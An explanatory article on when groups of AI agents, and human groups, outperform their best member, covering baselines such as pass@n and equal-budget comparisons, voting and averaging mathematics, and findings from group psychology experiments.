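# When groups of AI agents outperform their best member, and whether such groups can be overseen

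## What counts as a group beating its best member?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. It reads the task, takes an action, reads the outcome, and continues until it has a result. Developers now often set several agents to work on one task. A group is two or more agents that produce a joint result.

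Some groups of AI agents solve problems that none of their members can solve alone, while others do worse than their best member at several times the cost. Researchers disagree about how common each outcome is, and much of the disagreement is about whether to compare a group with its average member, its best member, or an equal number of agents that don't communicate.

The difference matters to overseers because developers and outside testers usually examine a model alone, while its users may run it in a group. Leon Staufer, who led an update of an index of AI agents, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-critical behaviours "emerge from the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself" as well as from the underlying model. Running agents in a group adds another source of such behaviours. A companion report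 to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles for testing and deployment.

### Ways to build a group

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the language model that does the reasoning, the tools it can call, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action from the record of past actions and results. A single-agent system has one loop of acting and observing results, however many tools it uses and however often it rereads and corrects its own draft. A single agent can therefore also use more computation by working for longer, which matters for fair comparisons with groups.

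In the simplest group, the agents don't communicate. Each works on the whole task alone, and a fixed rule, most often a majority vote, combines their answers. Papers often call it a majority vote even when the winning answer has only a plurality, meaning the most votes but not more than half. In a group discussion, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own before they settle on a joint one; many papers call this multi-agent debate. An orchestrator is an agent that splits the task, hands the parts to helpers and assembles what they return. On a shared board, or blackboard, agents post messages where the others can read them. Developers also mix these designs. For example, Kim and colleagues use the term "hybrid" for a group that has an orchestrator and also lets the helpers write to each other.

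The labels mean different things in different papers. In Kim and colleagues' "independent" group, the agents do not vote, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing groups with single agents, classes a vote over separate answers as "more samples" and reserves "more agents" for systems in which at least one model call reads another's output. The distinction matters because a vote, though the simplest kind of group, is also the baseline that a group of communicating agents must beat before its gains can be credited to communication.

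### The average member, the best member and the ceiling

The first two baselines come from psychologists who study human groups. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) uses the term weak synergy for a group that outperforms its average member working alone, and strong synergy for one that outperforms its best member. Weak synergy is easy to achieve. A group that only handed each question to one of its members would achieve it, as long as it chose slightly better than at random.

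Authors differ on whether a tie counts as strong synergy. Meslec and colleagues require the group to outperform its best member, and so does the review *Collective intelligence in teams*. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) also counts a tie. Counting ties makes sense when the question is whether a group wastes what its members know, since a group that always defers to its expert ties with the expert and wastes nothing. It makes less sense for a buyer, who would be paying for several agents to get the work of one. Strong synergy is therefore best defined as matching or exceeding the best member, with a note on which of the two each study found.

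The best member is the agent that scores highest alone over the whole set of tasks, though it may get some questions wrong that other agents get right. Picking a correct agent on every question, whenever there is one, would usually score higher than the best member. The resulting score is called the at-least-one-correct rate, or pass@n, and is the share of problems that at least one of n independent agents gets right.

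No method that only picks among the agents' answers can score higher than pass@n. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves this. If none of the n answers is right, there is no right answer to pick, whether by vote, by stated confidence or by a separate judge. Pass@n is an upper limit, not a working system, because reaching it requires a judge that finds a correct answer whenever there is one.

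### Three agents and ten questions

Suppose that agents A, B and C answer 7, 6 and 5 of ten questions correctly. The average member scores 6 and the best member scores 7. These scores alone don't determine the score of a majority vote, which also depends on which questions each agent gets right.

| | A is right on | B is right on | C is right on | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
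| Errors spread out | 1–7 | 4–9 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Errors nested | 1–7 | 1–6 | 1–5 | 6 | 7 |
| Lone right answers | 1–7 | 1–4, 8, 9 | 1–4, 10 | 4 | 10 |

When the errors are spread out, exactly two of the three agents are right on each of the first nine questions, so the group scores 9 and easily beats A. When the errors are nested, B and C are right only on questions that A also gets right. Only A is right on question 7, so the right answer has no majority, and the group scores 6, one below its best member.

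In the last row, all three agents are right on questions 1 to 4, and only one is right on each of the other six. At least one agent answers each question correctly, yet the majority vote scores 4, which is worse than C. The three accuracies are the same in every row, and only the overlap of errors changes. With these accuracies, the lowest and highest scores a majority vote can reach are 4 and 9.

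Pappu and colleagues measure the distance between a group and its best member with the relative synergy gap:

relative synergy gap = (best member − group) / best member

A gap of zero means the group matches its best member, and a negative gap means the group outperforms that member. The three rows of the table give −29%, 14% and 43%. For tasks scored by the size of the error, where lower is better, the numerator changes sign so that a positive gap still means the group did worse than its best member.

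A positive gap does not always mean that the group did worse than its best member. On their exam-style benchmarks, where different models do well on different questions, Pappu and colleagues replace the best member's score in the formula with a ceiling that is much harder to match, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. This raises the gap in the last row of the table from 43% to 60%, and the gap in the first row from −29% to zero. A group that scores 8 when its best member scores 7 and the ceiling is 9 has beaten its best member but still has a gap of 11%.

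### When every member is the same model

Many groups consist of copies of one model. The copies still give different answers, because the model normally picks each token partly at random, but over enough questions their scores differ only by luck. The best member is then no better than the average member, so the distinction between weak and strong synergy disappears. The sensible baseline is one copy's average score, since picking the highest scorer of five copies afterwards would raise the baseline only by chance. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) studies groups of up to 30 agents and likens such a group to a "crowd within", the psychologists' term for one person who gives repeated judgments.

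The comparison also depends on what the single copy gets to read. If each member of a group holds a quarter of the documents, a single copy with all of them is much harder to beat than one with only a quarter. He and colleagues give each independent agent the same information as one group member, and in one comparison they add an agent that has every fact.

With copies, though, the main worry is that the group uses more computation. Five copies that discuss a question for two rounds make about ten calls to the model, while one copy answering alone makes one. If the five do better, the reason may be the discussion or the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined nine published studies to see how much this affects their results. A group had beaten a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single agent could answer repeatedly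 and pool its answers.

The remedy is an equal budget: the group and its rival spend the same amount of computation, usually counted in tokens. This is less simple than it sounds. Suppose K agents talk for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the latest message of every other agent. Counting the tokens that the agents read as well as those they write, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi finds that the discussion costs as much as k separate answers, where

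k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

and r is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the answer takes up, the prompt being the rest. For five agents, two rounds and r = 1/2, k comes to 20. The fair rival to those five agents is a vote of twenty. He and colleagues count only the tokens that agents write, and on that count the same discussion costs about ten answers, if all the answers are equally long. Kim and colleagues match the total number of steps instead. All three procedures can claim to hold computation equal.

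*PACE* lists six resources that a comparison might equalise: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can match all of them at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi deals with this through a rule that seems right, under which the evidence required depends on the claim. A researcher who says that communication helped must show a gain over a rival that used at least as much of the relevant resources, while one who says it did not help needs only a rival that used no more and did at least as well.

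### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues arrange the baselines into what they call the equal-budget ladder, which they define for groups of copies of one model. They first convert the group's spending into a number n, the number of independent copies that the same tokens would pay for. A group then stands at

- level 1 if it exceeds a single copy;
- level 2 if it also exceeds the majority vote of n independent copies;
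- level 3 if it also exceeds their pass@n.

To reach any level above 0, a group needs a lead that passes a statistical test, so a tie is not enough. A group that fails to beat a single copy is at level 0.

The order of the tests matters. Pass@n can never be lower than the score of one copy or of the vote, so a group that beats pass@n also beats both of those. But a vote can score lower than a single agent, as the last row of the table showed, so beating a bad vote proves little. A vote can do worse than a single agent when each member holds only some of the facts and the facts they all share point to the wrong answer.

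Level 3 is the interesting one because no method of choosing among separate answers can exceed pass@n, so a group that does must have produced right answers through what its members passed to one another. Such a group may still be no more capable than one at level 2, because reaching level 3 also depends on how few tokens the group uses. If a copy has a probability p of answering a question correctly, n independent copies all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and pass@n is one minus the average of that probability over the questions. With p = 0.3 on every question, pass@n is 76% for four copies and 94% for eight. A group that is right 85% of the time therefore exceeds pass@n if it uses as many tokens as four copies, but falls short if it uses as many as eight. He and colleagues therefore split a change in a group's lead into a part due to accuracy and a part due to token use.

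### The right baseline depends on the task

So far this section has assumed questions with one correct answer. For other kinds of work, the best member can be far too easy to beat, or an unfair comparison. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, traced what a group accomplishes to its task, its members' resources and motivation, and how they coordinate. In 1972 Steiner published a classification of tasks by how members' contributions combine. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, use this classification to work out a group's potential, meaning what the same members would achieve if they worked separately and somebody combined their contributions in the best possible way. Fortuna and Bertalanič have matched Steiner's task types to AI tasks.

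In a disjunctive task, one member's right answer is enough. For example, if one agent solves a competition mathematics problem, the group can submit that solution, provided it recognises that the solution is correct. The group's potential on each problem is the best performance by any member, so its potential over a set of problems is the share that at least one member solves (the at-least-one-correct rate).

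In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates, as when several agents each forecast the probability of an event. According to the University of Oregon's teaching notes in *Task performance*, the group should do better than most of its members because averaging reduces errors. Such a group can score above pass@n, since the average of two wrong guesses, 80 and 120, is exactly right if the true value is 100.

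In an additive task, such as listing as many different research ideas as possible, the members' contributions add up. Any group should beat its best member at this, so the proper baseline is the sum of what the members produce separately, with duplicates removed. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck imagine people who can each pull 100 kg and groups of four that pull 105 kg. Such a group beats its best member but falls far short of the 400 kg its members could pull separately.

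In a conjunctive task, the group's potential is the performance of its weakest member. This potential falls as the group grows, since a larger group is more likely to include a very weak member. Fortuna and Bertalanič classify repairing a large codebase as conjunctive, insofar as it is a chain of steps in which one failure spoils the result. A group that merely matches its best member at such a task has done well. It can do so if the work can be divided and the hard parts go to the strongest agents.

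Steiner also allowed for discretionary tasks, in which the group chooses how to combine contributions. An orchestrator has a discretionary task when it decides case by case whether to take a vote or delegate. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that a task's type depends on how contributions are combined, not on the benchmark. A programming job is disjunctive if five agents each write the whole program and a test picks one that runs, but conjunctive if each agent writes one module and the program needs all five.

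## When do human groups beat their best member?

Psychologists have run experiments on group decisions for decades and have usually concluded that groups rarely beat their best member. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) describes this as the general consensus of earlier work on collective decisions. The exceptions deserve more attention than the usual result because they share a few features, some of which experimenters have been able to add or remove.

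### Problems with a demonstrable answer

The best-studied feature is demonstrability, meaning that a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out its conditions in 1986, and Levine and Smith (2013) summarise them in *Group Cognition*. The members must agree on a system for working out the answer, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to apply it. At least one of them must know the answer and be willing and able to explain it, and the others must be able to recognise a right answer. An algebra problem comes close to meeting all these conditions, but a jury's verdict does not.

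The easier a right answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members must start with it before the group adopts it. One is enough on problems such as algebra, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". It takes two on vocabulary or general knowledge questions, where a right answer is harder to prove. The larger faction usually prevails on matters of judgment. Suppose five people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem. Their group will solve it 83% of the time if one solver is enough (the group's at-least-one-correct rate), 47% if it takes two, and 16% if it takes three, which is worse than the 30% each member would manage alone.

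*The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* reviews research finding that strong arguments, rather than confident speakers, persuade a mistaken majority on such problems. In the Wason selection task, a well-known example, people see four cards, say A, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only those two could break the rule. *Due deference to denialism* reports that about 10% of people get the task right alone, but about 70% do when groups exchange reasons. If each member independently had a 10% chance of solving it, a group would need twelve members to have a 70% chance of including a solver. The groups in these experiments are much smaller, so some of them seem to have reached an answer that none of their members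 started with. Gains on logic problems are not always this large, however. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* found only a modest improvement when groups judged syllogisms.

Laughlin's strongest evidence comes from a code-breaking task. The experimenter randomly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J. On each trial, the solvers propose an equation, such as A + B, and learn the answer in letters, say F. They then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right. The aim is to crack the code in as few trials as possible. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) compared groups of two to five people with the best of an equal number of people working alone. This baseline is demanding because the best individual is whoever happened to do best on these same problems.

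Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals* reports that in experiments with 760 students, groups of three, four and five beat the best individual, needing fewer trials. Pairs did only as well as two people working separately, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, repeated the task with 90 students and got the same pattern. Trios took 6.7 trials on average, against 8.5 for the best of three individuals, while pairs took 8.87, the same as the best of two. The trios also chose more informative equations than the best individuals did. Of the trios, 20% wasted at least one trial on an equation equivalent to an earlier one, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of people working alone, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The trios' lead therefore seems to come partly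 from members checking each other's proposals, and not only from having a good solver in the group. There were only ten trios, but the larger experiments by Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues had similar results.

Groups did less well at discovering rules. In Laughlin's version of this task, the experimenter has a rule in mind, such as "diamonds", and shows a playing card that fits it. The group proposes a rule, tests it by playing another card, and tries again. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) found that groups of four matched only the second-best of four individuals at producing correct hypotheses, although they matched the best at avoiding implausible ones. Levine and Smith's account of demonstrability suggests why. Anyone can check whether a rule fits the cards so far, but nobody can prove which of several fitting rules is right, and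 groups often choose by counting supporters.

### The classroom tests

The most lopsided result in favour of groups comes from university courses. Michaelsen, Watson and Black (1989) had students take a multiple-choice and true/false test individually, then immediately retake it as a group. Both scores counted towards the course grade. Of 222 groups, 215 outscored their best member, which is called strong synergy.

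Tindale and Larson (1992) objected to comparing total scores. Because members know different things, a group can outscore its best member over a whole test even if every question it gets right is one that some member could have answered alone. They proposed "truth wins" as the baseline, which on such a test is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly alone. Groups never reached it. Stasson and Bradshaw (1995) also concluded that the group advantage appears in total scores but not on single questions.

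The two sides used different baselines, so neither refuted the other. The groups beat their best members but also lost some of what their members knew. A vote without discussion might have produced part of that lead.

The two baselines can differ widely. In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, a brain-imaging study, people were right 73.7% of the time in groups and 56.3% of the time alone. If three people working alone were each right 56.3% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least one would be right 1 − 0.437³, or 92%, of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower, because people fail on the same hard problems. Still, a group that does far better than one person may solve far fewer problems than three people working separately would solve between them.

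### Pairs who share their confidence

People can't prove many of their judgments, such as what they saw when they glimpsed a faint image, but they can say how sure they are. Bahrami and colleagues tested what pairs gain from sharing how sure they are. Two people watched two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display that contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

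The experimenters measured each person's sensitivity by the slope of the curve that relates their answers to the difference in contrast. A steeper slope means the person can detect smaller differences. The experimenters then compared several models of what partners might tell each other. In the model that fitted best, partners communicate only how confident they are.

The formula follows in a few steps. Suppose each person perceives the true contrast difference c plus random noise with a spread of σ, so that sensitivity s is proportional to 1/σ. Confidence is what the person perceived divided by that person's own noise. The pair adds the two confidences, counting them as positive for one display and negative for the other, and goes with the sign of the sum. The signal in the sum is c(1/σ1 + 1/σ2). The noise in each confidence has a spread of 1, so the noise in the sum has a spread of √2.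 Dividing signal by noise gives

s(pair) = (s1 + s2) / √2

Let s1 be the stronger partner's sensitivity. The pair beats that partner when (s1 + s2)/√2 > s1, which rearranges to

s2 > (√2 − 1) × s1 ≈ 0.41 × s1

Two equal partners are 41% more sensitive together than either is alone. A partner with 70% of the stronger one's sensitivity makes the pair 20% more sensitive than the stronger person alone, but a partner with only 20% of it makes the pair 15% less sensitive. This loss occurs because the weaker partner's confidence counts as much in the sum as the stronger partner's. If the partners could communicate both what they saw and how noisy their view of it was, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s1² + s2²), and a weak partner would never make the pair worse than the stronger person alone.

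Bahrami and colleagues ran four experiments:

- In 15 pairs of similar sensitivity, the pair reliably beat its better member.
- With 11 pairs, the experimenters secretly added noise to the images. Pairs kept their advantage when both partners or neither had the noise, but lost it when only one did. Most of the pairs in which the weaker partner fell below about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity did worse than the better partner.
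- When 14 pairs could exchange only their choices, with no discussion, they did no better than the better partner, even though they learned the correct answer after each trial.
- When 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, they still beat the better partner.

These experiments used small samples and a single kind of image, but the formula's fit is impressive because it predicted the 40% threshold before the second experiment tested it. *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion* reports a later experiment in which pairs also outperformed their better members, this time at spotting changes between images. The 22 pairs scored 0.918 for sensitivity, where 1 is perfect, against 0.889 for their better members.

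It is less clear whether the conversation itself matters. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* points out that the average of several estimates by one person can be better than any single estimate. Part of a pair's advantage may therefore come from having two judgments instead of one. Koriat (2012) paired people who had never spoken and adopted the answer of whichever was more confident, and this too beat the better individual. The method backfires on questions where people are confidently wrong. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes how real pairs still trust confidence in such cases, and so do worse than one person would.

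Similar skill also matters when people never talk. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors into the judgments of artificial groups, using rules such as following the majority or the most confident doctor. The groups beat their best doctor when the members were about equally accurate, and fell behind when accuracy differed too much. This held across different group sizes and levels of skill in the best doctor. The result extends the finding from the faint images to medical diagnosis, although the mathematics of votes is different.

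The evidence that discussion improves a group's answers is better for estimates of quantities. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a 2018 study by Navajas in which even brief discussion produced better answers than any method of combining individual answers.

### Facts that only one member knows

People also form groups because their members know different things. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether groups use this range of knowledge. They used a kind of task now called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the facts only one member knows favour the right one.

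Suppose three managers must choose between candidates A and B. There are ten equally important facts, six in favour of A and four in favour of B. All three managers know the four facts for B, while each knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each manager therefore knows four facts for B and two for A, so all three would vote for B, even though A is the better candidate.

Discussion may not solve this, because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each manager independently mentions each fact they know with probability p, a fact known to one manager comes up with probability p, and a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. At p = 0.3, these probabilities are 30% and 66%. On average, the group then hears 2.6 facts for B and 1.8 for A, so the discussion favours B, the wrong choice. It favours A on average only if each manager mentions more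 than 63% of what they know.

Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the same facts formed a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) later combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports an earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which found that groups tend to spend most of their time on what everyone already knows.

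Every member starts with a misleading set of facts, so the best member is a poor baseline here. One person with all the facts is again a more useful baseline.

Chance is only part of the explanation, because people also repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones once somebody has mentioned them. Likely reasons, according to Levine and Smith, are that shared facts are easier to remember, that they seem more trustworthy because others confirm them, and that people who bring them up appear more competent. Gigone and Hastie instead proposed that, before anyone speaks, members form a preference from the facts they hold, and that this preference then shapes both the discussion and the decision.

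The bias weakens when members are told who is expert in what, when a leader repeats unshared facts, when the task is presented as having a correct answer, and when the discussion runs longer. But more communication is not always better. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people on networked computers search for the highest-scoring number between 0 and 100 while seeing some or all of the others' guesses and scores. When many numbers look reasonably good, a group in which everyone sees everything tends to settle on an early find and miss better ones. Seeing fewer of the others' guesses helps on such problems, while on simple ones fuller communication gets the group to a good answer faster.

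### Is there a general factor of group ability?

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are better than others at almost everything. They gave 699 people in 192 groups tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and joint moral judgments. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

To measure this tendency, they used factor analysis, which psychologists use to derive general intelligence from individuals' test scores. It finds the single underlying factor that best accounts for the correlations between every pair of tasks. Each task gets a weight according to how closely it follows that factor, and a group's collective intelligence, or c, is the weighted sum of its standardised scores. In these studies, the factor accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in scores, and c predicted performance on a further task, such as playing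 checkers against a computer, better than the members' average or highest intelligence did. Groups scored higher on c when they included more women and when their members took more equal turns speaking and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor, c. The way members worked together predicted c better than their individual skill did.

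Bates and Gupta (2017) got nearly the opposite result. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women made the expected difference. Part of this disagreement may be due to measurement, since a short, noisy test of individual intelligence will understate what ability contributes, and more of the difference between groups will then be attributed to teamwork.

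Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed published data and argued that the support for the factor was weak. A few groups that make little effort will score badly on every task, and this alone can make scores on the tasks correlate. The larger sample of Riedl and colleagues makes chance an unlikely explanation for the correlations, but it does not answer this objection, because a larger sample will contain more groups that did not try.

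Even if c is real, it doesn't show whether groups achieve strong synergy. It ranks groups against other groups, so one near the top may still do worse than its best member.

### When a group is worth having

In human studies, groups are more likely to beat their best member when members can demonstrate that an answer is right, when they are similarly skilled or can recognise who is best, and when they share facts the others lack. A group may not need all of these conditions. The code-breaking trios had no private facts to share, and the doctors whose diagnoses Kurvers and colleagues pooled never had to convince anyone.

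When members' skills differ widely, a group's performance depends heavily on recognising its best member, and the discussion procedure can help. In the stepladder technique, people join the discussion one at a time, and each newcomer presents a view before hearing the others' views. Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998), in *Extending the stepladder technique*, compared groups that used it at their own pace with 26 conventional groups of four. The stepladder groups made better decisions, and their best members influenced decision quality more than the best members of conventional groups did.

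## When can voting or averaging beat the best member?

Old mathematical results show that a vote or an average of separate answers beats the best member mainly in groups whose members are about equally good and make different mistakes. Many groups of language models don't meet one of these conditions, and their votes then score below their best member.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how often a majority is right. The theorem assumes an odd number n of voters, two options of which one is right, and the same probability p of being right for every voter. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is then right with probability

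P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

If three voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. That probability rises to 0.837 with five such voters and 0.983 with twenty-five. In each case the majority is more accurate than the best member, who is right 70% of the time like everyone else.

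Now suppose the three voters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average is still 0.7, and the majority is right with probability 0.792, slightly more often than before but less often than the best member alone. The two weaker voters wrongly overrule the best member in 14.4% of all cases and correctly overrule it in only 3.6%, which accounts for the loss of almost 11 percentage points.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

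An obvious repair is to give better voters more weight. If both options are equally likely at the outset, a vote from someone with accuracy p multiplies the odds on the chosen option by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, so the logarithms of these factors add up. The rule with the fewest errors therefore gives each voter the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the option with the larger total. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for language models.

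In the example, the strong voter has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each. Even together they can't outweigh the strong voter, so no way of combining the three votes is better than following the strong voter alone. It would take six voters at 0.6, all in agreement, to justify overruling one at 0.9. When all voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is then optimal.

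More than two options can change the result. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a version of the rule for m wrong answers, all equally likely when a voter errs:

w = ln(m × p / (1 − p))

When there are many wrong answers, two mistaken voters will rarely choose the same one, so agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right. With ten options, m is 9, the strong voter's weight is 4.39 and the other two have 2.60 each. The two weaker voters have a combined weight of 5.20, so the group should now follow them when they agree. If the group follows any two voters who agree, and otherwise follows the strong one, it is right 92% of the time. It therefore beats its best member, which the earlier group with the same three accuracies did not.

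That gain depends on the members' wrong answers differing, but language models often choose the same wrong answer. The rule also requires each member's accuracy, which a developer must either measure on questions with known answers or estimate without known answers, as in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*.

### When an average beats the better estimate

For numerical estimates, the group can take a mean instead of a vote. Suppose two estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. The better one has errors with a standard deviation of σ, the other has errors r times as large, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The variance of the mean is

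σ² × (1 + r² + 2ρr) / 4

The mean beats the better estimate when this is less than σ², which simplifies to

r² + 2ρr < 3

If two estimates have uncorrelated errors, their plain mean beats the better estimate as long as the worse one's errors are less than 1.73 times as large. That limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.9, so two highly correlated estimators must be almost equal in skill for a plain mean to help.

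A weighted mean can beat the better of two estimates even when a plain mean can't. Suppose the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and the worse estimate's errors are typically r = 1.5 times as large as the better one's. A plain mean then has errors about 9% larger than the better estimate's, but giving the worse estimate a weight of one seventh makes them about 2% smaller. Well-chosen weights improve on the better estimate as long as ρ is below 1/r, though the gain may be too small to justify running a second agent.

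A more general identity, by Krogh and Vedelsby, holds even when the estimates are biased. On any question, the squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their estimates from the mean. The mean's squared error therefore can't exceed the members' average, and is lower whenever the members disagree. It can still be higher than the best member's. Suppose two agents give an event probabilities of 90% and 60%, and the event happens. The squared error of the mean is 0.0625, below the members' average of 0.085 but well above the better forecaster's 0.01.

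Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, applied this to forecasts of 113 real events. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models. The best division took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 lowered the group's score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Grok 4 ranked only third alone, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

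The result fits the mathematics, but it's weak evidence that mixing beats the best member at an equal budget. Aitchison and colleagues allowed at most three forecasts from any model, which ruled out taking all five from the best one. They also chose the winning division of forecasts using the same questions they scored it on, and gave no confidence intervals.

Sampling an answer from the average of two models' probabilities over whole answers can't give higher expected accuracy than the better model, because it amounts to choosing one of the models at random and using its answer (*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). Combinations that favour answers to which both models assign high probability don't have this limit. In the same paper's experiments, they beat the better model on most tasks, though not on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

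### Can diversity beat ability?

The best-known argument for mixed groups is a theorem in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The theorem is about agents that take turns improving a shared solution until none of them can improve it further, not agents that vote.

In a small example of this mechanism, four solutions have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Agent A can move from 1 or 2 to 4 but can't improve on 3. Agent B can only move from 3 to 4. From random starting points, A reaches an average of 3.75 and B reaches 2.75. Two copies of A still average 3.75 because they both get stuck at 3, while A and B together always reach 4.

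The theorem generalises this under three main assumptions: no agent always finds the best solution, any other solution can be improved by at least one agent, and one type of agent is better than all the rest. A large enough group drawn at random from a large enough pool will almost surely contain every type it needs. The group of top scorers will consist of copies of the best type and will get stuck wherever that type does. Hong and Page also simulated agents looking for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring, and random groups of ten beat groups of the ten best agents.

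Thompson (2014), a mathematician, objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem as stated is false if any two solutions have the same value, and that the repaired version follows almost immediately from its assumptions. Thompson also attributed the simulation result to randomness rather than diversity. Singer (2019) replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that the random groups do well because they are diverse. Grim and colleagues (2019) then varied the simulated problem and found that the best agents can win when good solutions lie near one another, so that skill carries over from one part of the problem to another. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes the use of copies in the theorem's group of experts and proves, under different assumptions, that ability beats diversity.

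The critics are right that the theorem can't show that diverse groups are better in general. It matters less that the proof is easy, since an easily proved theorem can still describe a real situation. For AI agents, the important assumption is that every agent can tell whether a change is an improvement. A weak agent therefore can't make the solution worse, though it could in a vote, where its wrong answers count as much as its right ones.

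### Thirty copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much voting and averaging improve as groups get larger. They tested 13 openly available models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in groups of up to 30 copies. Five of their benchmarks have definite right answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), GSM-Hard (the same problems with larger numbers), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

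| | One agent | At least one of 30 right | Change in plurality vote, 2 to 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

The at-least-one-correct rate rose by 5 to 20 points, but voting accuracy barely rose. Applying the jury theorem to each question separately explains why. Copies of a model answer any given question independently, but their chance of being right differs between questions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on six yes-or-no questions and 20% of the time on four others. One copy scores 56% on average. As more copies vote, the majority will get the six right and the four wrong, so voting accuracy levels off at 60%, while the at-least-one-correct rate approaches 100%.

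With more than two possible answers, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated the models' answer frequencies and used them to predict the votes' accuracy in 650 combinations of model, task and group size. The predictions were off by about half a point on average, which strongly supports this explanation.

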